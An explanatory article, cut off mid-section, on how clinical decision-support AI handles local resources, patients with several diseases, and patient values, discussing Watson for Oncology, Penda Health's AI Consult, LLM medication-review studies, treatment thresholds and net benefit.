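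A single Chinese version would not have been enough either. Coverage of osimertinib varied by province, and coverage of bevacizumab depended on the type of cancer. Each local version would also have needed regular updates. In Taiwan, doctors used the same guidelines as American doctors, but Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center said they often gave lower doses to limit side effects. These doctors would have had to adjust Watson's advice even when it recommended the right drug.

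Other disagreements would remain even with a local list. One of Liu and colleagues' lung cancer patients also had active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiation could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated it first. Watson needed to take account of the second disease, and Chinese drug approvals were irrelevant to that patient's case.

Nan Chen's colleagues in Bangkok were specialists and saw little use in a localized Watson that repeated their own practice. Their hospital followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer, so localizing Watson meant entering those guidelines. The Mongolian hospital had more use for the localized version, but a patient there could have received advice from software trained in New York and then adapted to the Japanese guidelines used in Thailand. Scientific American doesn't report whether anyone checked that advice against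 the drugs available in Mongolia.

### Newer tools in poorer countries

Language models have made localization much cheaper, because a hospital can describe its circumstances in ordinary words instead of having engineers rebuild the software. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried a tool called AI Consult with and without such localization. The tool uses a general-purpose OpenAI model to review a clinician's notes and suggest changes.

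*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the first version, which was not trained on Kenyan data and had no access to Kenyan guidelines. Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of its responses from 2024 and judged 99% of them at least mostly consistent with local guidelines. General training had evidently covered a good deal of Kenyan practice already. In one error, the system treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

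The researchers write that when the advice was inappropriate, it was often because the model suggested tests the clinics didn't have or drugs missing from the local formulary. This appears to have been rare, since their reviewers marked only 7 of the 1,469 responses as poorly suited to the patient's circumstances. But even a few such suggestions may do disproportionate damage. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool after it gave advice that didn't fit. Lost trust is one possible reason that clinicians left a potentially harmful plan unchanged in 362 cases where the model had offered helpful guidance, but there may be others. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, which studied the same tool, found that some clinicians skipped it because they felt able to manage the complaint on their own.

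For the next version, Penda added a description of its clinics and a summary of the relevant guidelines to the instructions the model receives with every case. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians' complaints then led to further changes, so that the tool stopped asking for tests Penda could not perform. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, and nobody used an unlocalized version at the same time, so it can't show how much of the effect came from localization.

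Penda also relaxed one of its standards. Early versions of its tool raised a red alert whenever a clinician's notes lacked certain parts of the patient's history. According to Korom and colleagues, the missing items "were not unreasonable" to ask for, but acting on every alert would have required too drastic a change in how the clinics worked. The decision was probably sensible, because clinicians soon stop using a tool that constantly interrupts them. Still, the tool now accepts a shorter history partly because busy clinics were already taking one.

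Other projects start from local guidelines or local practice. In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tested at two public facilities a tool built around Kenya's national rules for newborn care. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device itself and looks up guidelines before it answers, and warns that such a system is "only as good as the guidelines it can retrieve". If a country has no up-to-date guideline for a condition, the system has little to look up.

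*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) argues that epilepsy advice in poorer countries has to fit drug availability, cost and how often patients can return. It tests whether a model can learn local prescribing from clinicians' notes, which could produce advice that patients can follow. But these clinicians also face drug shortages and limited access to brain scans, so a model that predicts their prescriptions perfectly will reproduce the choices they made because the better drug was out of stock.

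### The dispute about fairness

The case for fitting advice to local resources is strongest when the best treatment depends on them. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) gives the example of a powerful mix of chemotherapy drugs with potentially fatal side effects. It may be the right choice at Memorial Sloan Kettering, where trained nurses can spot complications and intervene. At a small hospital without such nurses, a milder treatment may give the same patient a better chance of survival. A system that recommended the milder drugs there would give the patient the best advice available.

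Price, a law professor, considers a plainly impossible recommendation less dangerous than one for a treatment that the hospital can start but can't carry out safely. A doctor can easily ignore advice to use a machine the hospital doesn't own. By that reasoning, Watson's preference for immunotherapy in Beijing was mostly useless rather than harmful, since no doctor there could have acted on it.

One objection to adapting advice to patients' poverty is that it can make unequal care look correct. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, made a related criticism of IBM Watson's original training. She told STAT that the cases from Sloan Kettering's generally affluent patients left out the economic and social problems of people in poorer countries. She said that building those social divisions into the software makes the biases "even less easy for people to recognize".

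Training on local records would not remove that risk. Suppose a hospital trained a system on the Changsha cases, including each patient's residence. The system could learn that rural women with stage IV cancer seldom receive bevacizumab and stop suggesting it to them. A rural woman whose children were willing to pay would then get advice meant for someone who couldn't afford the drug. This would raise the system's concordance score, because its advice would match what doctors had done.

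Both sides can accept nedaplatin for a patient who can't tolerate cisplatin, because the reason is medical. They disagree about cases like bevacizumab, where the only obstacle is the price. Leaving the drug out saves a doctor from recommending something the patient can't have, but it also removes evidence that others could use. Watson routinely recommended bevacizumab for stage IV cervical cancer, and the study included only 26 patients at that stage, so the 18 who went without it were probably most of that group. An insurer deciding whether to cover the drug ought to see that figure, but a concordance study of a fully localized Watson would have recorded no disagreement.

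To judge whether a system is fair, one must also decide what to compare it with. *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* argues that the ethical assessment can differ between countries, because AI could be invaluable where there are too few health workers but might replace a workforce that already does the job well in a rich country. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that the right to health may require access to medical AI, but only where evidence shows that it improves a population's health over the status quo. Price warns against rejecting imperfect systems because they fall short of an ideal that poor patients don't have now.

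This is a good reason to use an adapted system where the alternative is no specialist, but it does not justify calling the adapted advice the best treatment. The physicians who rated Penda's visits knew what resources the clinics had, which was fair to the clinicians, who can't order a scan if the clinic has no scanner. A high rating therefore means the care was good given the clinic's resources. Patients at a richer hospital might have received more, and the ratings were not designed to measure that difference.

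Price also sees a danger in adapting a system too closely to local conditions. A system trained only in rural Indian health centers would suit other rural health centers, but it would lack the knowledge of specialists with better equipment and more experience. Access to that knowledge was the main reason for wanting AI there. He suggests that developers could include cost when they score treatments, though he expects this to be difficult.

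Unaffordable recommendations can sometimes be useful. Price describes a system that keeps suggesting PET scans at a community hospital without a scanner, until the staff press the hospital to buy one. He presents this mainly as a way for AI to drive up costs, and many hospitals would do more good by spending the money elsewhere. But he acknowledges that sometimes the hospital does need the scanner.

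## Several diseases at once: guidelines applied to one older woman

Even if a patient can get and afford a drug, it can be a poor choice because of the patient's other diseases. In 1999, 48% of Medicare beneficiaries aged 65 or over had at least three chronic conditions and 21% had five or more, according to *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, JAMA, 2005). Boyd and colleagues explored what happens when a doctor follows a separate guideline for each disease.

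The researchers imagined a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), all of moderate severity. They combined the guideline recommendations for her five diseases into one plan. To keep it simple and cheap, they chose generic drugs, the fewest daily doses and, where possible, drugs that treated more than one disease.

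The woman would still take 12 drugs. Eleven of them add up to 19 doses a day at five different times, and the twelfth is a weekly tablet for her bones. Without insurance, the drugs would cost her $406.45 a month at 2005 prices. The guidelines also recommend 14 other activities, such as exercise and dietary changes.

| Disease | Drugs in the plan | Monthly cost | Example of a possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
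| High blood pressure | Hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril | $38.98 | Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar and weaken glyburide |
| Type 2 diabetes | Glyburide, metformin, aspirin, lovastatin | $140.19 | Aspirin and naproxen together raise the risk of bleeding |
| Osteoarthritis | Naproxen, omeprazole | $104.98 | Naproxen can raise blood pressure and weaken hydrochlorothiazide |
| Osteoporosis | Alendronate, calcium with vitamin D | $70.32 | Calcium can lower the level of alendronate in the blood |
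| COPD | Ipratropium, albuterol | $51.98 | None listed |

Some of these conflicts are minor. Boyd and colleagues note that hydrochlorothiazide probably has a small effect on blood sugar, and their schedule separates the alendronate from the calcium by an hour. Others are harder to avoid. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but under the diabetes guideline she may need to avoid it if diabetes has badly damaged the nerves in her feet.

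### How correct advice goes wrong

Her joint pain shows how one reasonable prescription can lead to another:

1. She takes naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for osteoarthritis.
2. She takes low-dose aspirin because she has diabetes. Together, aspirin and naproxen make bleeding more likely.
3. She takes omeprazole to protect her stomach. It is the most expensive drug in the plan, at more than eight times the price of the naproxen.
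4. Omeprazole belongs to a class of drugs that can worsen osteoporosis, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*.
5. Naproxen also raises her blood pressure. A doctor who looks only at the blood pressure reading might add yet another drug.

The exercise shows that a doctor could follow every guideline and still create new risks for this woman. A reviewer who checked her treatment one disease at a time would find nothing wrong. Boyd and colleagues feared that insurers would make this problem worse by paying doctors according to how closely they followed guidelines for single diseases. Because the patient is invented, the exercise can't show how often such treatment plans harm people, or whether she would do better with fewer drugs.

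One cause is who takes part in the trials behind the guidelines. Researchers have often excluded older people, and those they include tend to be fitter than others of their age, according to *Systematic review of clinical practice guidelines recommendations about primary cardiovascular disease prevention*. An analysis cited in *Multiple diseases and polypharmacy in the elderly* found that 9% of participants in cancer drug trials were older than 75, compared with 31% of US cancer patients. A drug's average benefit in such trials may not apply to a woman with five diseases.

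The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of drugs. Five drugs form 10 pairs, while 12 drugs form 66. Guidelines cover few of the combinations of diseases a doctor will meet. *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice*, a 2011 analysis of 16 guidelines, found that 15 had specific advice for patients with one additional disease, but only three had it for patients with two.

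Finally, the work of treatment adds up. Checking her feet takes the woman a minute, and sitting upright after the weekly tablet takes half an hour, but she has to fit these around 19 daily doses, a special diet and regular tests. If she remembered each dose 95% of the time, independently of the others, she would take all 19 on about 38% of days. None of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan on patients or the relatives who care for them.

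### Time to benefit

Some treatments help within hours or days. Others prevent an illness that might occur years later, so a patient may die of something else before benefiting. The time to benefit is how long a patient must take a treatment before its expected benefit appears.

Suppose 1,000 people take a hypothetical drug to prevent heart attacks. It prevents none in the first two years and 10 a year after that. It also causes 5 serious bleeds a year from the start. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a bleed is as bad as a heart attack.

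| Years on the drug | Heart attacks prevented | Serious bleeds caused | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 more people harmed than helped |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 5 more harmed than helped |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Even |
| 10 | 80 | 50 | 30 more helped than harmed |

After *t* years (where *t* is at least two), the drug has prevented 10 × (*t* − 2) heart attacks and caused 5 × *t* bleeds, so the two are equal at four years. A patient who will live another ten years has good reason to take the drug, but one who will live another three is more likely to be harmed than helped. A guideline that recommended the drug to both would be wrong for the second patient, even if the trials behind it were flawless.

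Doctors can only estimate how long someone will live. Some patients with a life expectancy of three years live for six, by which time this drug would have done more good than harm. Age alone is also a poor guide, since many 79-year-olds live another ten years. But each additional serious disease makes it less likely that a patient will live long enough to benefit.

For Boyd's patient, the delay matters most for drugs like lovastatin and alendronate, which she takes to prevent future heart disease and fractures. It matters much less for naproxen and her inhalers, which relieve symptoms quickly. Of the nine guidelines, only the one for diabetes compared the time to benefit with life expectancy. It suggested that looser blood sugar control may be appropriate for patients who probably don't have long to live.

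### Scoring one disease at a time

An AI system could produce the same 12-drug plan and still get a perfect score if its developers tested it with five separate questions. Naproxen would be a correct answer for osteoarthritis and aspirin for diabetes, but the test wouldn't check whether the two are safe together. A system that has the whole record may still use it poorly. Watson recommended new drugs for a Korean patient who had responded well to the old ones, and in Changsha its recommendations matched doctors' much less often for older patients.

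Wu and colleagues had this problem with a team of AI agents, each a language model in the role of a medical specialist. In an early version, every specialist proposed its own drug plan and the software merged them, which often added unnecessary or redundant drugs. They then had an AI general practitioner look for conflicts first and consult specialists only about those. On four test cases, the AI general practitioner alone did about as well as the team.

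One of their cases resembles Boyd's. A 76-year-old woman takes aspirin after a brief interruption of blood flow to her brain. The aspirin causes an ulcer, and the drug that protects her stomach worsens her osteoporosis. The preferred answer was to replace the aspirin with clopidogrel and stop the stomach drug, although the researchers also accepted keeping the stomach drug, in line with current guidelines. Only one of the four models, all now outdated, gave the preferred answer. Most of the models' errors across the four cases were omissions.

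Newer models have similar trouble with diagnosis. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had six models interview simulated patients with one to four conditions. The models could ask up to 20 questions and then had to name every condition. No model named the exact set in more than 10% of cases.

Models named at least one of a patient's conditions more often when the patient had more of them, since more answers counted as correct. But their rate of fully correct answers fell almost to zero for patients with four conditions. A test that required only one correct diagnosis would have hidden this decline and made the patients with the most conditions seem the easiest to diagnose.

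Poor questioning was only part of the reason. When the models received the full record in one of the two sets of cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a fully correct answer for 76% of patients with one condition, 23% of those with two and 4% of those with three. The records contained the necessary information, since a simple statistical model identified at least 79% of the combinations from them. But the scoring was strict, and a single extra diagnosis made an answer wrong. No doctors took the test, and the other set of cases came from a tool for treating children.

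### Language models and long drug lists

Language models do well on textbook questions about prescriptions. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) gave 27 hospital pharmacists in China a two-hour, closed-book exam of 100 questions, and gave language models the same questions. On questions with one correct option, the best model, Grok-4, answered 94% correctly, compared with 90% for the most senior pharmacists and 83% for the most junior. On written answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.43 out of 1, and the most senior pharmacists scored 0.32.

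The exam favored the models in some ways. Pharmacists can look things up at work, and many specialize in one area of medicine, while the exam covered many. The cases came from training textbooks, which usually supply the facts needed for the answer. Even so, the 2025 models outscored professionals at finding errors in prescriptions.

Real patients' records proved harder. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on the records of 277 patients of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to look for problems with each patient's drugs and propose solutions. A clinician with expertise in medication safety graded the results.

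The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem (100% sensitivity) and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who didn't (83% specificity). But it got everything right, including the problems and what to do about them, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. Far more often, the model misjudged the patient's circumstances, acted on uncertain information or proposed an unsafe way to make a sensible change. One patient was a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure, coronary heart disease and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other kinds of heart drug. The model recommended restarting all of them. The clinician judged this inappropriate for her, though it might have been good advice for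 a younger patient.

The model had no free-text notes, which might have explained why she stopped. A doctor with the same data might have struggled too, but the study didn't test doctors working unaided. The clinician also saw the model's answers while grading them, which probably made the scores too generous. Normand and colleagues estimate that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if doctors had followed the advice without checking it.

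A later study suggests that models can avoid dangerous advice and still give incomplete answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 201 cases of older patients with several diseases for *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*. For each case, a system had to recommend a treatment and identify drugs to avoid, necessary precautions and alternatives. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fully correct answers in 32% to 38% of cases and unsafe answers in no more than 0.5%.

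The researchers' system, ATLAS, which checks each patient's drugs and diseases against a network of guideline rules, got 92% fully correct. The comparison favors ATLAS, because the answer key also came from guidelines and the other models did not have the same rules to consult. When systems had to discover missing facts by asking up to three questions, ATLAS scored only 24%, though the best of the others scored 8%. Three clinicians who reviewed 40 cases without knowing which system had written the answers rated ATLAS 4.11 out of 5 for correctness and Gemini 3.77, a much smaller gap than the automated scores would suggest.

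The newest models do better at reconciling guidelines, at least for diet. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 76 invented patients, many of whom had diseases that call for conflicting diets. For example, a patient with obesity may need at least 1 gram of protein a day per kilogram of adjusted body weight, while one with advanced kidney disease may need no more than 0.8, so a patient with both diseases cannot follow both recommendations.

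The five commercial models met 81% to 92% of the requirements on each patient's checklist, and their scores were no lower for patients with more diseases. They fully resolved 57% to 89% of the conflicts between guidelines. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores, and the judges flagged 5% to 8% of their answers as containing a serious safety problem. The judges were other language models, but a dietitian who checked a sample agreed with them on 90% of items.

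These results are much more encouraging than those from the NHS, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The models had instructions to consider all the diagnoses and drugs together, and each case listed the relevant facts. No dietitian wrote plans for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models did better or worse than a professional would have.

### Reviewing the whole list

Writing a guideline for every combination of diseases would be impractical. Boyd and colleagues started from the 15 most common chronic diseases, which have 3,003 possible combinations of five. Several guidelines now address multiple conditions in general, according to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a 2024 article from an international working group of guideline developers.

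Current advice for patients on many drugs centers on a structured medication review, which covers everything the patient takes, including non-prescription and complementary medicines. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy*, published in 2026, describes what the reviewer should do:

- Confirm that there is still a reason for each drug.
- Adjust doses to how well the kidneys and liver work.
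- Look for duplicate drugs, interactions and missing treatments.
- Find out whether the patient actually takes the drugs.
- Plan what to monitor and what to reduce or stop.

The most basic reviews use only the list of drugs, and more thorough ones add medical records or information from the patient. The NHS model had records but had no way to get the 80-year-old's reason for stopping her heart drugs.

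Software can already do some of this work. Two widely used sets of criteria, Beers and STOPP/START, help doctors find drugs that are often unsuitable for older people, and researchers have applied both to the records of a whole Canadian province. But *Appropriateness over Numbers*, another 2026 review, notes that introducing decision support widely has not by itself improved hard outcomes.

For Boyd's patient, a reviewer would probably start with naproxen, because it is involved in several of the conflicts. If she could manage her joint pain another way, she might not need omeprazole either. Stopping both would remove 3 of her 19 daily doses and save $104.98 a month, about a quarter of the total. It could also lower her blood pressure and her risk of bleeding. Her doctor might still keep the omeprazole, since aspirin alone can cause bleeding, and she might find that nothing else relieves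 the pain as well as naproxen.

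## Patient values: the same risk, different right answers

Boyd's patient might keep taking naproxen because pain bothers her more than the chance of a bleed. Another woman with the same five diseases might decide the opposite, and neither would be making a medical mistake. Even with complete information about their diseases, software couldn't identify the better treatment for each woman.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, criticized Watson for Oncology on these grounds in the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2019. By her account, Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back, so the goal of a longer life was built into the ranking. Some patients would give up months of life to avoid months of chemotherapy, but they got the same ranking as everyone else. The doctor saw no sign on the screen that anyone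 had chosen a goal, and McDougall feared that people would see the computer as "figuring out the right answer".

The doctor and patient could still discuss the list afterwards, but McDougall thought this was too late because a patient's values should shape the ranking, not just the patient's response to it. A patient who wanted to avoid chemotherapy would have to start by turning down the option marked green.

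McDougall based her description of the ranking partly on IBM's marketing, but STAT found that the grades came from the judgment of a few specialists, as in the bladder cancer session. This strengthens her complaint about hidden values. A doctor can adjust for a rule that always maximizes survival, but nobody outside the project could say how the New York specialists had weighed survival against side effects, or whether they had done it the same way for every cancer.

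Patients' wishes did conflict with Watson's advice in practice, as some of the disagreements in Bangkok and Changsha showed.

### Value-flexible design

McDougall proposed "value-flexible" design as the remedy, because treatment software would need to rank the same options differently for patients with different values. Engineers already practiced value-sensitive design, in which they work out what matters to the people a technology will affect and build the product to support it. But McDougall pointed out that this work mostly concerns values a whole community shares. Her precedent was a city-planning simulation whose designers refused to favor any group's values and let each group judge the alternatives by its own.

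An invented example shows how such a ranking could work. Treatment A gives a patient 16 months of life, 8 of them with severe side effects. Treatment B gives 11 months with hardly any side effects. Let *w* be the value of a month with severe side effects, as a fraction of a good month. A is then worth 8 + 8*w* good months and B is worth 11, so A is better if *w* is above 3/8.

A patient who counts a bad month as half a good one gets the equivalent of 12 good months from A and should choose it. A patient who counts it as a quarter gets the equivalent of only 10 and should choose B. Ranking by survival would put A first for both patients.

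The numbers of months can come from trials, but only the patient can supply *w*. Her *w* may change as the illness progresses, and McDougall asked whether software could keep up. Some goals don't fit the formula at all. If a woman mainly wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in three months, the difference between 11 and 16 months hardly matters to her.

### Di Nucci's reply

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci rejected McDougall's argument for three reasons. One was that Watson used machine learning and was not AI, so it didn't deserve the fear that the word "AI" arouses. This objection barely weakens McDougall's argument, which would apply equally to a ranking printed on paper.

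Di Nucci also argued that machine learning is well placed to include patients' values, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He added that a general argument should not depend on one version of one company's product. He and McDougall disagree less than it seems, because both think that software should take account of what patients want. McDougall's proposal assumes that it can, but only experiments can show whether it does.

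Di Nucci's best point was the distinction between advice and decisions. Watson gives the doctor evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient then decide together. He held that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in the advice. He also thought it odd to worry about ranked lists only when software produces them, since doctors have always pressured patients by how they present the options.

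The distinction works for some kinds of advice. "Treatment A adds five months of life and eight months of side effects" is evidence that patients with opposite values can both use. "Treatment A is recommended" includes a view on whether the extra time is worth the side effects. Advice can also become the decision when the doctor cannot judge it, as at the Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela accept in *Ethics of medical AI* that there is a continuum, from Watson having very little influence over the recommendation to having full control of it.

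The comparison with doctors is fair, and McDougall acknowledged that many doctors don't share decisions well. But a patient can ask why a doctor prefers an option, or go to another doctor who disagrees, whereas a second hospital using Watson would have shown the same grades.

Di Nucci ended with the opposite worry, that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A single score that blended survival, side effects and a guess about the patient's wishes would have this problem. To avoid it, the software could show each treatment's expected results first and the patient's ranking separately, with the weights visible. The doctor could then change *w* and see whether the ranking changed.

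McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that she had never predicted disaster and that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggested judging Watson by value-congruence, which measures whether the treatment a patient chooses fits what the patient says matters most. The measure comes from research on decision aids, which are leaflets and programs that help patients compare options. Researchers could randomly assign patients to see either a ranked list of treatments or only the expected results of each, then compare how well the choices in each group fit the patients' values.

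### The treatment threshold

Values also affect whether to treat when a diagnosis is uncertain. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the standard formula for this decision in 1975. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Both *B* and *H* are measured relative to no treatment, in the same units.

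Treatment brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Treating is better when this is above zero:

- *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*
- *pB* + *pH* > *H*
- *p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The last fraction is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, and patients can reasonably differ about that ratio. A violinist may be more reluctant than most people to take a drug that can numb the fingers. A parent of small children may care more than most about not missing a curable cancer.

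The two patients below each have a 20% risk of the disease. The middle rows are based on 100 hypothetical people with the same risk and values as the patient, 20 of whom have the disease.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of *H* to *B* | 1 to 9 | 1 to 2 |
| Treatment threshold | 1/10, or 10% | 1/3, or 33% |
| Benefit to the 20 with the disease | 20 × 9 = 180 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
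| Harm to the 80 without it | 80 × 1 = 80 | 80 × 1 = 80 |
| Result of treating all 100 | 100 better | 40 worse |
| Right decision at 20% risk | Treat | Don't treat |

A program that estimated a 20% risk for both patients would be equally accurate for both. If it used a single cutoff to turn that risk into advice, the advice would be wrong for one of them. With a cutoff of 15%, it would recommend treatment that the second patient shouldn't have. With a cutoff of 25%, it would advise the first patient against treatment that was worth having.

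The patients' different values affect the decision only when the risk is between their two thresholds. At a risk of 5% neither patient should have the treatment, and at 60% both should. A doctor therefore needs a long conversation about values only with patients whose risk is close to a threshold that a reasonable person might have.

The formula also needs a well-calibrated risk estimate, and it covers only the choice between treating and not treating. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer added a third choice, testing first. Testing makes sense for risks in the middle, where the result could change the decision.

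### Who should set the cutoff

The philosopher Jonathan Birch and colleagues applied this reasoning to medical AI in 2022, with breast cancer screening as their main example. Some AI systems score each mammogram for the likelihood of cancer. A developer who programs the software to recommend further tests above a certain score has decided how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one cancer found. Birch and colleagues argued that the software should either show the probability, so that the clinician and patient can decide, or adjust the cutoff to the patient.

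For the second option, they suggested a questionnaire like the ones financial advisers use to gauge how much risk an investor will accept. A woman might say, for instance, whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumor than risk missing a cancerous one. They also surveyed American patient groups, and most respondents disliked the idea of software hiding its uncertainty or dealing with it without considering what they wanted.

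The threshold formula makes it hard to defend one cutoff as the best choice for each person. The alternatives are also difficult, because many women have never heard of overdiagnosis, the discovery of a cancer that would never have harmed them, so they can't easily say how much they would mind it. Some have no preference. Birch and colleagues acknowledged both problems and accepted that the software needs a sensible default.

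Showing only the probability may not help either. A busy doctor could apply the same unstated cutoff to every patient, which would be even harder to notice than a cutoff in the software. A visible default cutoff that the doctor can change seems better than a hidden one, although it still applies someone else's values to patients who never discuss it.

### Net benefit

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used the treatment threshold in 2006 to compare prediction models. Their measure, net benefit, counts the people a model correctly flags for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it flags wrongly. For *n* people and a threshold of *t*:

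Net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The last fraction equals *H*/*B*. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. At 33% it is 1/2, so two false alarms do.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease. Model X finds 90 of them and raises 300 false alarms, while model Y finds 60 and raises 100. The last two columns show the net benefit per 1,000 people, measured in cases found.

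| Strategy | Cases found | False alarms | At a 10% threshold | At a 33% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 300 | 90 − 33.3 = 56.7 | 90 − 150 = −60 |
| Model Y | 60 | 100 | 60 − 11.1 = 48.9 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 450 = −350 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model X is better for people with a 10% treatment threshold, and model Y is better for those with a 33% threshold. Model Y becomes the better of the two at about 13%. At a 33% threshold, following model X would be worse than treating nobody. Above 37.5%, following model Y would also be worse than treating nobody.

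The usual accuracy measures aren't enough to decide which model to buy. Model X has higher sensitivity (90% against 60%), while model Y has higher specificity (89% against 67%). Model Y also classifies more people correctly (86% against 69%), but a program that flagged no one would classify 90% correctly without helping anyone.

X and Y could even be the same model with a low cutoff and a high one. A hospital would then have no reason to choose between them, since it could keep the underlying risk score and apply each patient's own threshold.

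### Values in language models' choices

A language model that recommends a treatment has no cutoff for a doctor to look up. Researchers find out what it favors by giving it cases with two medically reasonable options and recording which one it recommends.

In one such case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses food supplements. Clinicians had to say whether to place a feeding tube against her will. According to *Clinical AI needs visible value labels*, a summary of a 2026 article by Goldberg and colleagues, 47% of the clinicians put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing imminent harm first. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another, so a patient could get a different answer depending on which model the hospital had bought.

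Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 models on 50 dilemmas of this sort. They labeled each option by its effect on the four traditional principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The models were not given the labels. Each model answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered every case once.

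The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. But 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians.

Consistency isn't a fault in itself, but it becomes a concern when one model advises many patients. The patients of 25 physicians would encounter a range of opinions, but if a hospital relied on one model, all its patients would get the same opinion. A physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent as the model, but the study didn't test that.

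Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each principle had in the choices. Autonomy accounted for 43.7% of the weight among the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for four of the models: GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of most individual physicians.

The exact weights are sensitive to how the options are labeled. When other physicians relabeled the options, they agreed with each other only 59% of the time, and just 2 of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four principles. The comparison with the physician panel changed less, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from it. But the panel was a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals, so being far from it doesn't prove that a model is wrong.

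The models' written answers usually discussed values on both sides before choosing one. So a doctor who reads that a model considered the patient's wishes can't conclude that those wishes had much influence on its answer.

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in 208 cases about rare diseases. All 11 models they tested favored justice, choosing the option labeled that way in 57% to 70% of the cases that offered one. Justice most often meant dividing resources equally, for example by questioning a therapy that takes a disproportionate share of the budget. A doctor who asked such a model about one patient might get an answer based on the budget but presented as medical advice.

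The choices also varied with the decision-maker in the case. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models would choose the option favoring autonomy were 5.7 times as high when the decision fell to an individual instead of a committee. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. But they compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case, so some of the effect may come from the cases' subject matter. About nine in ten of the GPT models' answers on justice came from committee cases, and a committee that divides scarce resources is supposed to consider fairness.

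The two studies also differ on how much models vary. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of model made almost no difference to which values took priority, while the models tested by Chandak and colleagues varied about as much as the physicians did. Zhao's group asked for a single letter and Chandak's for a written recommendation, and the cases were different. The results describe how certain models behaved on certain cases, so they don't establish that a model will favor the same values in every consultation.

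### Responding to what the patient says

A model's default matters less to the patient if the model changes its advice after hearing what the patient wants. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether four models do this, using one cancer case and one cardiology case. Basu added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" and had the models rate how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

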